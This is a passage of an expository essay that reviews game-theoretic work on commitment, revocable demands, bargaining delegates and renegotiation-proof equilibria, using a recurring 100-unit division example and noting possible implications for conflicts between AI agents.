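The same approach extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to any two-player game with finitely many actions. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) let each player either make a conditional commitment or decline to commit. They prove that, if the set of possible commitments is rich enough, any pair of average payoffs the players could jointly produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. An efficient equilibrium therefore always exists.

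In the 100-unit example, B can limit A to 40 by locking in 60, and A can do the same to B, so every division that gives each agent at least 40 on average is an equilibrium. If the agents could lock in demands of any size, each could leave the other with nothing, and every division would be an equilibrium.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other, so Kalai and colleagues had to define them carefully. For example, two shops might each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both adverts. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, rather than to the resulting action. Each shop would then have to state a price for every advert its competitor might place.

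In their proof, a commitment consists of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same plan, they carry it out, using their two numbers to run any lottery it includes. If they name different plans, each takes its fallback action. The fallback must keep the other player's payoff low enough to deter that player from departing from the plan.

In the 100-unit example, the fallback is to lock in 60. Suppose A names a plan that gives it 55 units on average, while B names an even split. The plans differ, so both agents lock in 60 and get nothing. Each agent's commitment is part of a different efficient equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they should choose.

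Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with so many equilibria, the players need a high degree of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two would probably manage this if they could talk first. That seems right for a buyer and seller who are content to talk before signing anything. In a commitment race, however, each agent fears that the other will commit while they are still talking.

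It also matters whether the agents want the same outcome. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies simpler commitments, in which each player promises to respond to the other's action in a certain way. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises, but both players prefer cooperation, so it is clear which they should choose. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same activity but disagree about which one. One activity gives them 1 and 2, the other gives them 2 and 1, and they get nothing if they fail to match. Both activities fit the same matching promises, so the players still disagree about which to choose.

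Another difficulty in the 100-unit example is that A harms itself by punishing B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a defector is also the best way to protect oneself. But A can deter B from locking in 60 only by being ready to lock in 60 too, and so lose the 40 units it could still have had. A must either include this response in its conditional commitment or accept 40.

### A commitment that gives way

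Suppose A commits to demand 60, but to accept 40 if B is already locked in at 60. B considers the same policy. If both adopt it, neither is locked in, so they need another rule for dividing the prize. Say they then settle at 50 each.

Each agent can now choose between this policy and an unconditional demand for 60. An agent using the conditional policy gets 50 against another agent using it and 40 against an unconditional demand. These are the same payoffs as staying flexible, so the agents are back in the original game of Chicken, with the same 20% threshold for committing. Calling the policy a demand for 60 doesn't change this, because B has no reason to give way to a demand that A would abandon.

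This supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's worry that an agent that visibly gives way encourages high demands. If B reads A's conditional policy before choosing its own, B locks in 60 and A gets 40. A would have got 60 with an unconditional demand, so it loses 20 units by showing that it is flexible.

This reasoning requires B to see or predict A's policy. If B chooses without any information about A, then A's flexibility can't encourage B to demand more. But if B is certain to see A's policy in time, A can make an unconditional demand without risking a clash. The danger is greatest between these extremes, when each agent has a good chance of influencing the other but neither can be sure.

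A could instead build the damaging response into its program, which would settle at 50 with an identical program and lock in 60 against any other. If both agents submit this program, neither can gain by switching to an unconditional demand, because that would leave both with nothing. A rigid agent also seems to lose nothing by using this program. It gets zero against an unconditional demand, as it would if it made an unconditional demand itself, and it gets 60 against a counterpart that gives way.

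But this last claim assumes that the counterpart gives way to A's program just as it would to an unconditional demand. The counterpart might give way only to a demand that has no exceptions. An agent that expects this has a reason to leave out every exception, including one that would have allowed a fair settlement.

### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes a case of this kind. Two people instruct their AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

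| Assistants' choices | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Person 2 might submit a program that chooses slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1", and otherwise chooses slot 2. This seems like a sensible compromise, because person 2 gets their favourite slot with anyone willing to accept it and avoids a clash with anyone certain to insist on slot 1.

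Suppose person 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that person 2 will submit this conditional program, and a 40% chance that person 2 will submit "always slot 2". If person 1 submits "always slot 1", the conditional program gives way to it, so person 1 expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A more flexible program could not get slot 1 from the conditional program, which gives way only to that exact text. With any other program, person 1 could at best meet at slot 2 in both cases, which is worth 1. The unconditional demand is therefore better, and would be whenever the chance of facing the conditional program is above one third.

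If person 2 holds the corresponding beliefs about person 1, person 2 submits "always slot 2". The assistants then choose different slots and both people get nothing, even though each person chose the best program given their beliefs. The programs could read each other perfectly, but neither had an instruction that used what it read.

If both people had submitted conditional programs, they would still have ended up with nothing. Each program gives way only to one exact text, and neither would have found that text in the other, so each would have chosen its owner's favourite slot.

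More capable agents might have better beliefs, as a defender of the reply could argue, but this would help only if their reasoning led them to the same slot. Person 1 might follow person 2's reasoning, expect "always slot 2" and agree to meet then. But person 2 could equally follow person 1's reasoning and agree to slot 1. If both give way because each expects the other to insist, they miss each other again. *Safe Pareto Improvements* points out that earlier work on program games concentrated on equilibria and did not study failures to coordinate on one. The example leaves out programs that can renegotiate after a clash, which might allow the two people to meet after all.

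### Commitments that take time to verify

In a program game, the programs read each other before anyone acts. Outside such models, an agent may lock in a successor's behaviour before others can verify it. A policy that gives way can still prevent a disaster if the successor does nothing irreversible until it checks the other side's commitment. Two unconditional demands will clash even if each side eventually verifies the other.

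Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each locks in a demand for 60 unless it has already seen the other do so. There is a 10% chance that both commit before either sees the other's commitment, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, and the second agent accepts 40. Each agent then expects 0.45 × 60 + 0.45 × 40 = 45 units. If A switched to always giving way, B would never see a rigid commitment, so B would always lock in 60 and A would get 40. Both agents therefore stick to rigid demands, although each would get 50 if both were flexible.

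More generally, if c is the probability that both agents commit before either sees the other's commitment, each agent's expected payoff is 50 × (1 − c), which exceeds 40 when c is below 20%. Faster verification makes clashes rarer but also makes rigid demands more attractive, because each agent is more likely to influence the other in time. Verification that is quick but not immediate can therefore leave some risk of a clash without giving either agent a reason to be flexible.

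Public ledgers illustrate another problem with timing. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever orders pending commitments before the ledger records them can read them, simulate what would happen, and insert a new commitment just before or after another agent's. Agents could also disrupt communications so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive. In the Boomerang protocol, where the agent that publishes first has the advantage, whoever orders the entries could see a pending demand for 60 and place their own demand ahead of it.

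Cryptographic proofs could help by showing that an agent is running the program it committed to. When Sun and colleagues wrote, such proofs could handle neural networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but they made the network take 10 to 20 times longer to run. Most systems instead watched for breaches and penalized them. Sun and colleagues warn that this works poorly when there is a small chance of an extremely large payoff, as there would be in many of the conflicts that worry AI safety researchers.

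### Passing a clash to another level of bargaining

Agents might also plan for clashes between their commitments. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments, in which agents try to resolve a clash at one level by bargaining at the next. If A and B both demanded 60, they would move to a second level and bargain again instead of immediately getting nothing. Clifton claims only that this would reduce the risk from incompatible commitments.

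The value of such a hierarchy depends on what happens at the last level. Suppose there are two levels, and the second is the original 100-unit game. If the agents play its mixed equilibrium, each expects 48 units and they clash 4% of the time. A clash at the first level therefore gives each agent an expected 48 units instead of zero. If B locks in at the first level, A gets 48 by locking in too and 40 by staying flexible. If B stays flexible, A gets 60 by locking in and 50 by staying flexible.

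Both agents therefore lock in at the first level, whatever they expect the other to do. They always reach the second level, where they face the same 4% risk as they would without a hierarchy. Adding more levels would not help, because the agents would pass through every level but the last in the same way. With demands of 90, they would still clash at the last level 64% of the time.

The agents would have more reason to settle early if they lost something by moving to the next level. Suppose each loses 18 units. A clash at the first level is then worth 48 − 18 = 30 units, less than the 40 from giving way. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent now locks in at the first level half the time, so they reach the second level 25% of the time. The overall chance of a final clash falls from 4% to 1%. But each agent expects only 45 units, compared with 48 without the hierarchy, because they lose 18 units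 whenever they reach the second level. Outsiders who would suffer from a final clash could still benefit.

Repeated bargaining can also make little progress even when the agents agree on something in every round. *Safe Pareto Improvements* proves that, for any fixed number of rounds, agents may end up barely above the lowest payoff that each could get in an efficient outcome. In the 100-unit example, each would get little more than 40. This can happen if each agent makes only tiny concessions because it thinks the other will probably concede almost everything by the last round.

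A hierarchy is more useful if the next level gives the agents a new way to settle. Kalai and colleagues describe a lottery that needs no outside referee. Each agent seals a choice of 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, A could get 60 units and B 40, and if they differ, the reverse. An agent that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting 60 whatever the other does, so each can secure an average of 50. Both agents would still lock in at the first level, but this would do no harm.

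But they would have to agree on the lottery before making their first commitments. An agent that considered itself stronger might insist on better odds, and demands about odds could clash just as demands for units do. Each agent also has to decide how to treat a counterpart whose commitment has no second level. If A would give way to such a counterpart, B gets 60 by leaving out the second level, instead of an average of 50 from the lottery. If A would rather accept a clash, B does better by including the second level, but B has to know this before committing.

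## Commitments that can be withdrawn by their maker or rewritten with a delegate

An agent might also commit early and plan to back out if the commitment turns out badly. It then doesn't have to list in advance the circumstances in which it would back out, because it can decide when the time comes. But a commitment brings bargaining power only so far as it is hard to undo. Schelling described the essence of the commitment tactic as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

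Schelling's example of a house buyer shows how hard a commitment must be to undo. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and bets $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he bet only $500, he would still gain by buying at any price below $19,500, and a seller who knew this would have little reason to settle for $16,000. He has to bet about $4,000 before paying more than $16,000 would leave him worse off than not buying. But if the seller has meanwhile committed to $19,000, a bet that large stops him from buying, whereas with the $500 bet he could still buy the house and come out $500 ahead.

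### Withdrawing after a clash

Suppose A and B have both locked in 60, and each can now withdraw its demand by giving up k units. An agent that withdraws alone gets 40 − k, and the other gets 60. If both withdraw, each gets 50 − k. If neither withdraws, the deadlock is permanent and both get nothing.

If B holds out, A chooses between 40 − k and 0, so A withdraws if k is below 40 and holds out if k is above 40. Now suppose both agents know that A's cost is 45 and B's is 15. A will not withdraw, so B withdraws and gets 25, while A gets 60. Each agent therefore wants its own cost to be visibly above 40 and the other's to be below 40. Agents that once raced to commit now have a reason to race to raise their own withdrawal costs. If both raise them above 40, neither withdraws and the clash is permanent.

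Larger demands make this trap easier to fall into. An agent facing a locked-in demand of 90 gains by withdrawing its own demand only if the cost of withdrawing is below 10.

If both costs are below 40, the agents are again playing Chicken, because each would withdraw if it were sure that the other would hold out, but would rather the other withdrew. If each holds out with probability s, holding out is worth 60 × (1 − s) and withdrawing is worth 50 − 10s − k. These are equal when s = (10 + k) / 50. The table shows what happens if the agents are alike and play the mixed equilibrium when deciding whether to lock in and whether to withdraw.

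| Cost of withdrawing | Each locks in | After a clash, each holds out | Permanent clash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 4% | 48 units |
| 5 | 100% | 30% | 9% | 42 units |
| 10 | 71% | 40% | 8% | 43 units |
| 20 | 38% | 60% | 5% | 46 units |
| 30 | 26% | 80% | 4% | 47 units |
| 40 or more | 20% | 100% | 4% | 48 units |

When agents can withdraw for free, the risk of a permanent clash is 4%, the same as when they cannot withdraw. Being able to withdraw makes them lock in more readily, which cancels out its benefit. A moderate withdrawal cost increases the risk because it is low enough to encourage agents to lock in but high enough to make them reluctant to withdraw. The risk peaks at about 11% when withdrawing costs between 6 and 7 units. The table excludes the equilibria in which one agent gives way.

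The cost of withdrawing may depend partly on the other side. Schelling observed that a negotiator who concedes needs an excuse, or nobody will believe his next commitment. His opponent can supply one by arguing that the concession is consistent with what he originally said. For example, a union that has staked its reputation on a wage figure might accept fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. In the 100-unit example, A could end a clash by using such an argument to reduce B's cost from 45 to 35. Schelling added that having such an "out" available weakens the commitment, so an agent that wants to look immovable will avoid leaving one.

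### Costs that agents learn only after committing

So far both agents have known from the beginning how costly it would be to back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of Schelling's tactic, in which two sides announce demands at the same time without knowing these costs. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own cost but not the other's, and both then decide whether to withdraw. Each may make an aggressive demand in the hope that backing down will turn out to be too costly for itself but not for the other side.

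*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces Crawford's findings in a simpler model, in which a side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize is worth. If each side independently has a probability q of being stuck with its demand, there is always an equilibrium in which they end in permanent disagreement with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

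Disagreement can be unavoidable even when the sides are usually free to withdraw. Suppose q, the chance that a side cannot withdraw its demand, is 10%. B demands 50 of 100 units, and A considers demanding 55 instead of 50. An agent that can withdraw is better off doing so, since the other may be stuck. If both withdraw, each takes what the other offered, 50 for A and 45 for B, and they share the remaining 5.

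| Who can withdraw | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Only B | 9% | 55 | 45 |
| Only A | 9% | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 1% | 0 | 0 |

A expects about 52 units, compared with 50 if it had asked for half. An even split is therefore unstable, because A gains by accepting a 1% chance of disaster, and B could gain the same way. A would have less reason to take the risk if it expected to be stuck more often.

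Dutta's own model gives a more hopeful result. The cost of withdrawing can be anything from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to withdraw. A large demand then has a new disadvantage, because it leaves the other side too little to make withdrawing worthwhile. Suppose A has demanded 70 of 100 units, B has demanded 60, and withdrawing would cost either of them 35. A would gain 5 by withdrawing, because B's demand leaves it 40. B would lose 5, because A's demand leaves it only 30. A therefore withdraws, and B gets the 60 it demanded because its demand was smaller than A's.

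When both sides face the same cost, each wants to demand slightly less than the other, and Dutta proves that disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, disagreement also cannot occur as long as high costs are likely enough.

Dutta argues that in politics, what each side would lose by backing down often becomes public. In 2011, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, and at first nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had enormous support, which he would have lost by retreating. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

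But the result depends on the cost of withdrawing being able to take intermediate values. If withdrawing is either free or impossible, asking for slightly less does not make it easier for the other side to give way. Dutta finds that disagreement can then occur in equilibrium again, even though everyone sees the costs. A commitment that an AI writes into its own code may be closer to this case, if the AI can either edit the code at will or not at all.

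### Costs that rise with the concession or with time

In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, both sides announce the share they would like and can later accept less, at a cost that depends on how far they retreat. Under certain assumptions about these costs, there is only one equilibrium, and a side's share rises with its own marginal cost of conceding. For example, if A loses 2 further units for every unit it concedes, while B loses only 1, A ends up with 60 units and B with 40.

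This explains why agents want to face a penalty for retreating, but it does little to show whether they would clash. Muthoo uses the Nash bargaining solution to determine what each side gets, given their announced shares and the penalties for retreating from them. The model thus assumes that agents with incompatible demands have a settlement they will both accept, which the two AGIs with rival ideas of fairness lacked.

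In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008), which does not assume a settlement, players may change their minds as often as they like before a deadline. Each change lowers the player's payoff, and later changes lower it more. With two players and two actions, there is only one equilibrium in which both players act sensibly at every point, and it does not depend on the order or timing of the moves.

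Suppose A and B have ten hours before their choices in the 100-unit example become final. Changing a demand costs A 10 units for every hour that has passed, and costs B 5 units per hour. If both demand 60, A would no longer withdraw after four hours, because that would cost more than the 40 units it would gain. B could still gain by withdrawing until the eighth hour. B would therefore be the one to withdraw, so it does better to stay flexible from the beginning and take 40. A gets 60 even if B announced a demand first, because A becomes unwilling to withdraw sooner.

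This is one of the few models in which agents reliably avoid a clash because they can back out. They avoid it because they both know how they differ and each sees every move the other makes. If news of their choices took nine hours to arrive, both costs would already have passed 40, and neither agent would withdraw. Caruana and Einav find that players may delay for strategic reasons even when they can see every move.

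Delay also occurs in some equilibria of a later model, from Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. Players can revise their demands over many rounds, but backing down reduces a player's payoff. They agree immediately if they would jointly abandon any plan that both wanted to replace.

### Bargaining through a delegate

An agent can also make retreat difficult by letting someone else do the bargaining. Schelling pointed out that a delegate may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a messenger who can't be reached before the deadline. Or the delegate may have its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. An AI could similarly delegate to a successor that is unable to depart from its instructions, or one that itself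 prefers a clash to a concession.

Instructions that A can change alone are a revocable commitment. Suppose instead that A and its delegate have a contract that they can change only together. Under the contract, the delegate pays A a penalty of 50 units if it accepts less than 60. B has locked in a demand for 60, so only 40 units are available, and the delegate refuses them to avoid the penalty. But the penalty would only move units from the delegate to A. If A and the delegate cancel it, they have 40 units to share instead of none. B can foresee that they will cancel it, so the contract gives B no reason to demand less.

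A commitment can still be renegotiated when the penalty is owed to an outsider. In Schelling's house example, the seller can offer the third party who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, because it wins nothing if the seller carries out a threat to sell for $16,000. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all. Schelling also imagined institutions that specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

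*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with investments in physical capital. A firm that builds an extra factory to discourage a rival still has the factory when the rival arrives, but the parties to a contract can cancel it once they both prefer to. Most earlier work on contracts as commitments ignored this.

### What the delegate knows

In Dewatripont (1988), *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, a firm tries to keep a competitor out of its market by signing a contract with its workers. The contract would lead the firm to produce so much after the competitor entered that entry would be unprofitable. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers may both prefer to produce less. If they have the same information, they will rewrite the contract, so it does not deter entry. If one side knows something the other does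 not, they may be unable to agree on a cut in output because no new terms would give the informed side a reason to be truthful, and part of the original threat then survives.

In the 100-unit example, suppose that B has locked in 60 and that A's delegate would lose either 10 or 35 units by accepting the remaining 40, perhaps through damage to its reputation. Only the delegate knows which. A thinks there is a 40% chance that the loss is 35, and can make a single offer of compensation. An offer of 35 would always persuade the delegate but leave A with 5 units. An offer of 10 would leave A with 30 but succeed only 60% of the time, so it is worth 18 units to A on average. A therefore offers 10, and 40% of the time the delegate refuses, even though A and the delegate could both have gained from a higher offer.

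Now suppose B sees A's contract before deciding what to demand. If B locks in 60, it gets 60 when the delegate gives way and nothing otherwise, so it expects 36 units. If B gives way, it gets 40, so it gives way even though A is free to renegotiate with its delegate. If A had known the delegate's cost, it would have paid the delegate enough to give way, and B could have locked in 60 without risk.

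Dewatripont notes that private information usually hurts the parties to a contract when they want to share risk, but can help them when they want to commit against outsiders. It can also lead to permanent clashes. If B had locked in 60 before it could see the contract, the same private information would have left a 40% chance that both sides got nothing.

Later work extends this to a wide range of games. According to *Commitment without Reputation*, a player who moves second can use a contract with a third party even if the two cannot promise not to renegotiate it. If the first mover can observe the contract, the second mover gets the highest payoff available from any strategy that survives renegotiation. In *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) consider another obstacle to rewriting a contract, that a player may be unable to prove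 a better one exists. For example, A's delegate might report that B is locked in at 60 and ask permission to accept 40. If A cannot check the report, it may refuse because it suspects the delegate just wants an easier job.

### Secret contracts and secret amendments

If B does not know what is in A's contract with its delegate, the terms cannot affect B's behaviour, so A may as well give the delegate the orders that suit A best given what it expects B to do. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that secret contracts do not change the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, such as getting it to work hard, and that the delegate and its principal (the party that employs it) have the same preferences over income and effort.

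Katz expects these conditions to fail in most cases. Terms that the principal adopts for ordinary reasons can then commit the delegate as a side effect. For instance, to make its delegate bargain hard, A might pay it only for units above 40. The delegate would then gain nothing by accepting 40. B might be able to infer these terms without reading the contract, because A would have wanted them even if they had no effect on B.

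An agent could also announce a contract and then change it in secret. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals whose delegates have private information and play a game against each other. Each principal can secretly renegotiate its announced contract, both before and after its delegate learns the private information. The announcement can still matter, because a delegate can refuse to replace the announced contract with one it likes less.

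Whether it does matter depends partly on how one delegate's actions directly affect the other's principal and on how the delegates respond to each other. Firms that compete on price usually match each other's cuts, while firms that compete on quantity usually produce less when a rival produces more. Caillaud and colleagues find that in their model the possibility of renegotiation is crucial for announcements to have any effect as commitments. They compare competition on price and on quantity, so their results do not settle what would happen in a game like the 100-unit example, where incompatible demands destroy the whole prize.

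In that example, the possibility of a secret amendment can cause a clash. Suppose A has publicly ordered its delegate never to accept less than 60, but B thinks there is a 70% chance that A has secretly allowed the delegate to take 40. B then expects 42 units from locking in 60, compared with 40 from giving way, so it locks in. If A has left the order unchanged, both get nothing. To prevent this, A would have to convince B that no secret amendment exists, which is as difficult as proving that it has made no secret commitment.

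## Renegotiation-proof equilibria and what they say about threats

A contract with a delegate has no force against outsiders if both parties to it would rather cancel it. Threats that two agents make against each other can fail for the same reason. If carrying out a threat would hurt both agents, they have a reason to agree to drop it, and an agent that expects this has no reason to fear the threat. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly. Their work supports the idea that capable agents would not stay in a conflict that both want to end, but it assumes that the agents remain free to change their strategies by agreement.

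### A threat that both players would drop

In Tennenholtz's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose A and B play this game every day forever, and each values a payoff tomorrow at δ times the same payoff today. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

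They could plan to cooperate until someone defects and to defect forever after that. A player who cheats then gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day, so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. Once defection starts, neither player gains by cooperating alone. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by departing from it alone, whatever has happened so far.

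But the two players could agree to abandon the plan. Suppose A cheats on Monday. From Tuesday the plan gives each of them 1 a day, and A can propose that they go back to getting 2 a day. B would gain as much from this as A. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) argues that it is inconsistent to assume the players would refuse. Before Monday both believed they could sustain cooperation, and one breach gives them no reason to think otherwise.

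But if A expects B to agree, A loses nothing by cheating. A gets 3 on Monday and 2 on every later day, so the threat no longer deters A from cheating. The chance to renegotiate helps both players after a breach, but it can lower what they can expect to get at the outset by making a breach more likely.

### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

The players can solve this problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. They cooperate as long as nobody cheats. If one of them cheats, the cheater cooperates the next day while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the cheater refuses to cooperate that day, the same punishment applies the following day.

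Under this punishment, cheating brings 3 today and 0 tomorrow, instead of 2 on both days. The offender gains 1 today but loses 2 tomorrow, so cheating is not worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2. The offender accepts its penance under the same condition, because refusing brings it 1 today instead of 0, but 0 tomorrow instead of 2. The victim is willing to carry out the punishment because doing so earns it 3.

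The offender would still like to skip the penance, but the victim would not. The average daily payoffs below use δ = 0.9, which gives later days less weight.

| What happens from now on | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual defection forever | 1 | 1 |
| One day of penance, then cooperation | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Both players prefer cooperation to endless defection, but the victim prefers the penance to immediate cooperation.

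Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a future that both players like less than another future it prescribes in different circumstances. The plan with one day of penance passes this test, but the plan with endless defection fails because, after a breach, both players would rather start the plan over.

Farrell and Maskin also give a general condition under which sufficiently patient players can sustain a pair of average payoffs in this way. For each player, there must be a punishment that leaves that player with less than its normal payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least its own normal payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by making the condition slightly stricter.

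In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the chance to renegotiate doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain. Endless defection and a single round of penance both deter cheating when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that mutual cooperation can be weakly renegotiation-proof. Farrell and Maskin add that it requires no more patience than it would if renegotiation were impossible, but they regard this as unusual. The result depends on being able to hold a cheater to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept while the victim does very well.

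A version of rock-paper-scissors shows the opposite extreme. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Two players who choose at random tie a third of the time and get 1/3 each on average. If they took turns winning, they would average 1/2 each. If they could not renegotiate, patient players could sustain this arrangement by threatening to go back to random play forever.

If the players can renegotiate, they need a punishment that hurts the offender without hurting the victim, and this game has none. To stop A from winning often, B has to be unpredictable, but then B cannot win more often than A could with a best response. Farrell and Maskin prove that no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium of this game gives the players more than 1/3 each. For almost all choices of payoffs, though, sufficiently patient players have at least one efficient weakly renegotiation-proof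 equilibrium.

### Disagreements about the right test

The weak test compares a plan only with itself. A plan to defect every day, whatever happens, passes because it always prescribes the same future. Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stronger test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and the players would never both prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Unconditional defection fails because the plan with penance gives both players 2 instead of 1. The plan with penance passes because, even on the day of penance, no other way of playing would make both players better off. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the strong test as arguably more satisfactory because it allows comparisons with other plans.

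Sometimes no plan passes the strong test. In Farrell and Maskin's example, two firms sell the same product, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. The firms would like to share monopoly profits. To punish one firm for cheating, the other has to keep its price low but still make a profit. If it charged a predictable price, the offender could charge slightly less and take almost all of that profit. The punisher therefore has to randomize its price, and it often charges less than a monopoly would, which wastes some of the profit. At some point in any such plan, both firms would prefer a different plan that passes the weak test. But that plan also needs wasteful punishments, so the same objection applies to it. Farrell and Maskin report that no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists here when the firms are patient enough.

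Farrell and Maskin also suspect that the strong test is too strict, since it can reject a plan merely because both players would prefer an alternative that is not itself believable. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, who independently arrived at the weak test at the same time under another name, dealt with this difficulty differently. Suppose two players consider leaving plan P for plan Q, which looks better at the moment. They might realize that Q would later prescribe something they both like less than what P offers, and conclude that Q would not last either. Bernheim and Ray call a set of equilibria "consistent" if the players can answer every challenge to it this way, either directly or through a chain of such comparisons. A consistent set always exists. Farrell and Maskin reply that the players might not find this reasoning convincing, especially if Q also belongs to a consistent set.

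Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, rejects the weak test. An endlessly repeated game has the same structure after every period, so players can sustain cooperation only if the past affects what they do next. Pearce argues that a theory of renegotiation has to let the past affect what players expect and which statements they believe. His theory allows a plan to include periods that both players dislike. They abandon such a period only if they could switch to a plan that would not leave them as badly off under any circumstances.

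Suppose A and B punish cheating with two days of mutual defection. With δ = 0.9, this deters cheating, and each expects an average of 1.81 a day when the punishment begins. The weak test rejects the plan because both would rather cooperate at once and get 2. On Pearce's view, they cannot justify skipping the punishment by switching to the plan with penance, because that plan would sometimes leave an offender with only 1.8. Mutual defection forever fails Pearce's standard, since the plan with penance never leaves either player with as little as 1.

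The theories therefore agree that endless punishment would not survive renegotiation, but they disagree about shorter conflicts. On Pearce's view, two agents could continue a conflict for a while even though they understand that it hurts them both, because they need the same kind of punishment to protect later agreements. Greater intelligence would not obviously lead them to stop sooner.

Distrust may also keep punishments believable. *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that a player who has cheated will struggle to persuade others that it won't cheat again. If A cheats and then offers to resume cooperation, B might refuse because it expects A to break that agreement too. In some games this makes much more cooperation possible than the theories of Farrell and Maskin or Bernheim and Ray allow.

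### Experiments with and without a second conversation

Two sets of experiments tested whether people cooperate less when they have a chance to renegotiate. In both, players first chose whether to cooperate and could then punish a breach in a second stage. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, let some pairs send messages only before the game and let others also communicate during it. Messages sent before the game significantly increased cooperation when players could not communicate again, but the effect was significantly smaller when they could. This fits the theory, since an early threat is less convincing if both players know they can later agree not to carry it out.

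Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found the opposite effect on cooperation. Students at Case Western Reserve University played a two-period game in which each chose a low, medium or high price. In the first period, they earned 60 points each if both chose high and 15 each if both chose low. A student who chose medium against high earned 114, while the other lost 24. In the second period, every pair of matching prices was an equilibrium, and each student earned 30 points if both chose low, 90 if both chose medium and 120 if both chose high.

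Two subjects who chose high prices throughout earned 180 each. If one cheated in the first period and both chose low prices in the second, the cheater earned only 144. The threat of low prices was therefore enough to deter cheating, but a threat of medium prices was not, because the cheater would still have earned 204. After one subject cheated, however, both would do best to choose high prices anyway, which would bring the cheater's total to 234. Renegotiation theory predicted that subjects who could talk between the periods would agree to do this, and that cooperation in the first period would therefore collapse.

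The subjects played the game 20 times, each time with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4% of subjects chose the high price in the first period. After that, one group of 64 subjects could chat before each game, and another group of 76 could chat before each of the game's two periods. In the first group, cooperation jumped, declined for several games and then recovered, and 72% of subjects chose the high price in the last game. In the second group, cooperation was higher and never declined.

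The subjects renegotiated, as the theory predicted. The table shows how often subjects who had kept an agreement to charge high prices chose the high price again in the second period, and how often subjects explicitly threatened to punish cheating with low prices.

| | Chat before the game only | Chat before both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chose high again after the partner kept the agreement | 97% | 100% |
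| Chose high again after the partner cheated | 45% | 65% |
| Conversations before the first period with an explicit threat | 14% | 2% |

After one subject had cheated, at least one of the pair proposed high prices in 89% of the second conversations. In 64% of the pairs where this happened, both subjects then chose high prices. Financial punishments became so weak that, by the fifth and sixth games with chat, a subject who broke an agreement could expect to earn 35 points more than one who kept it.

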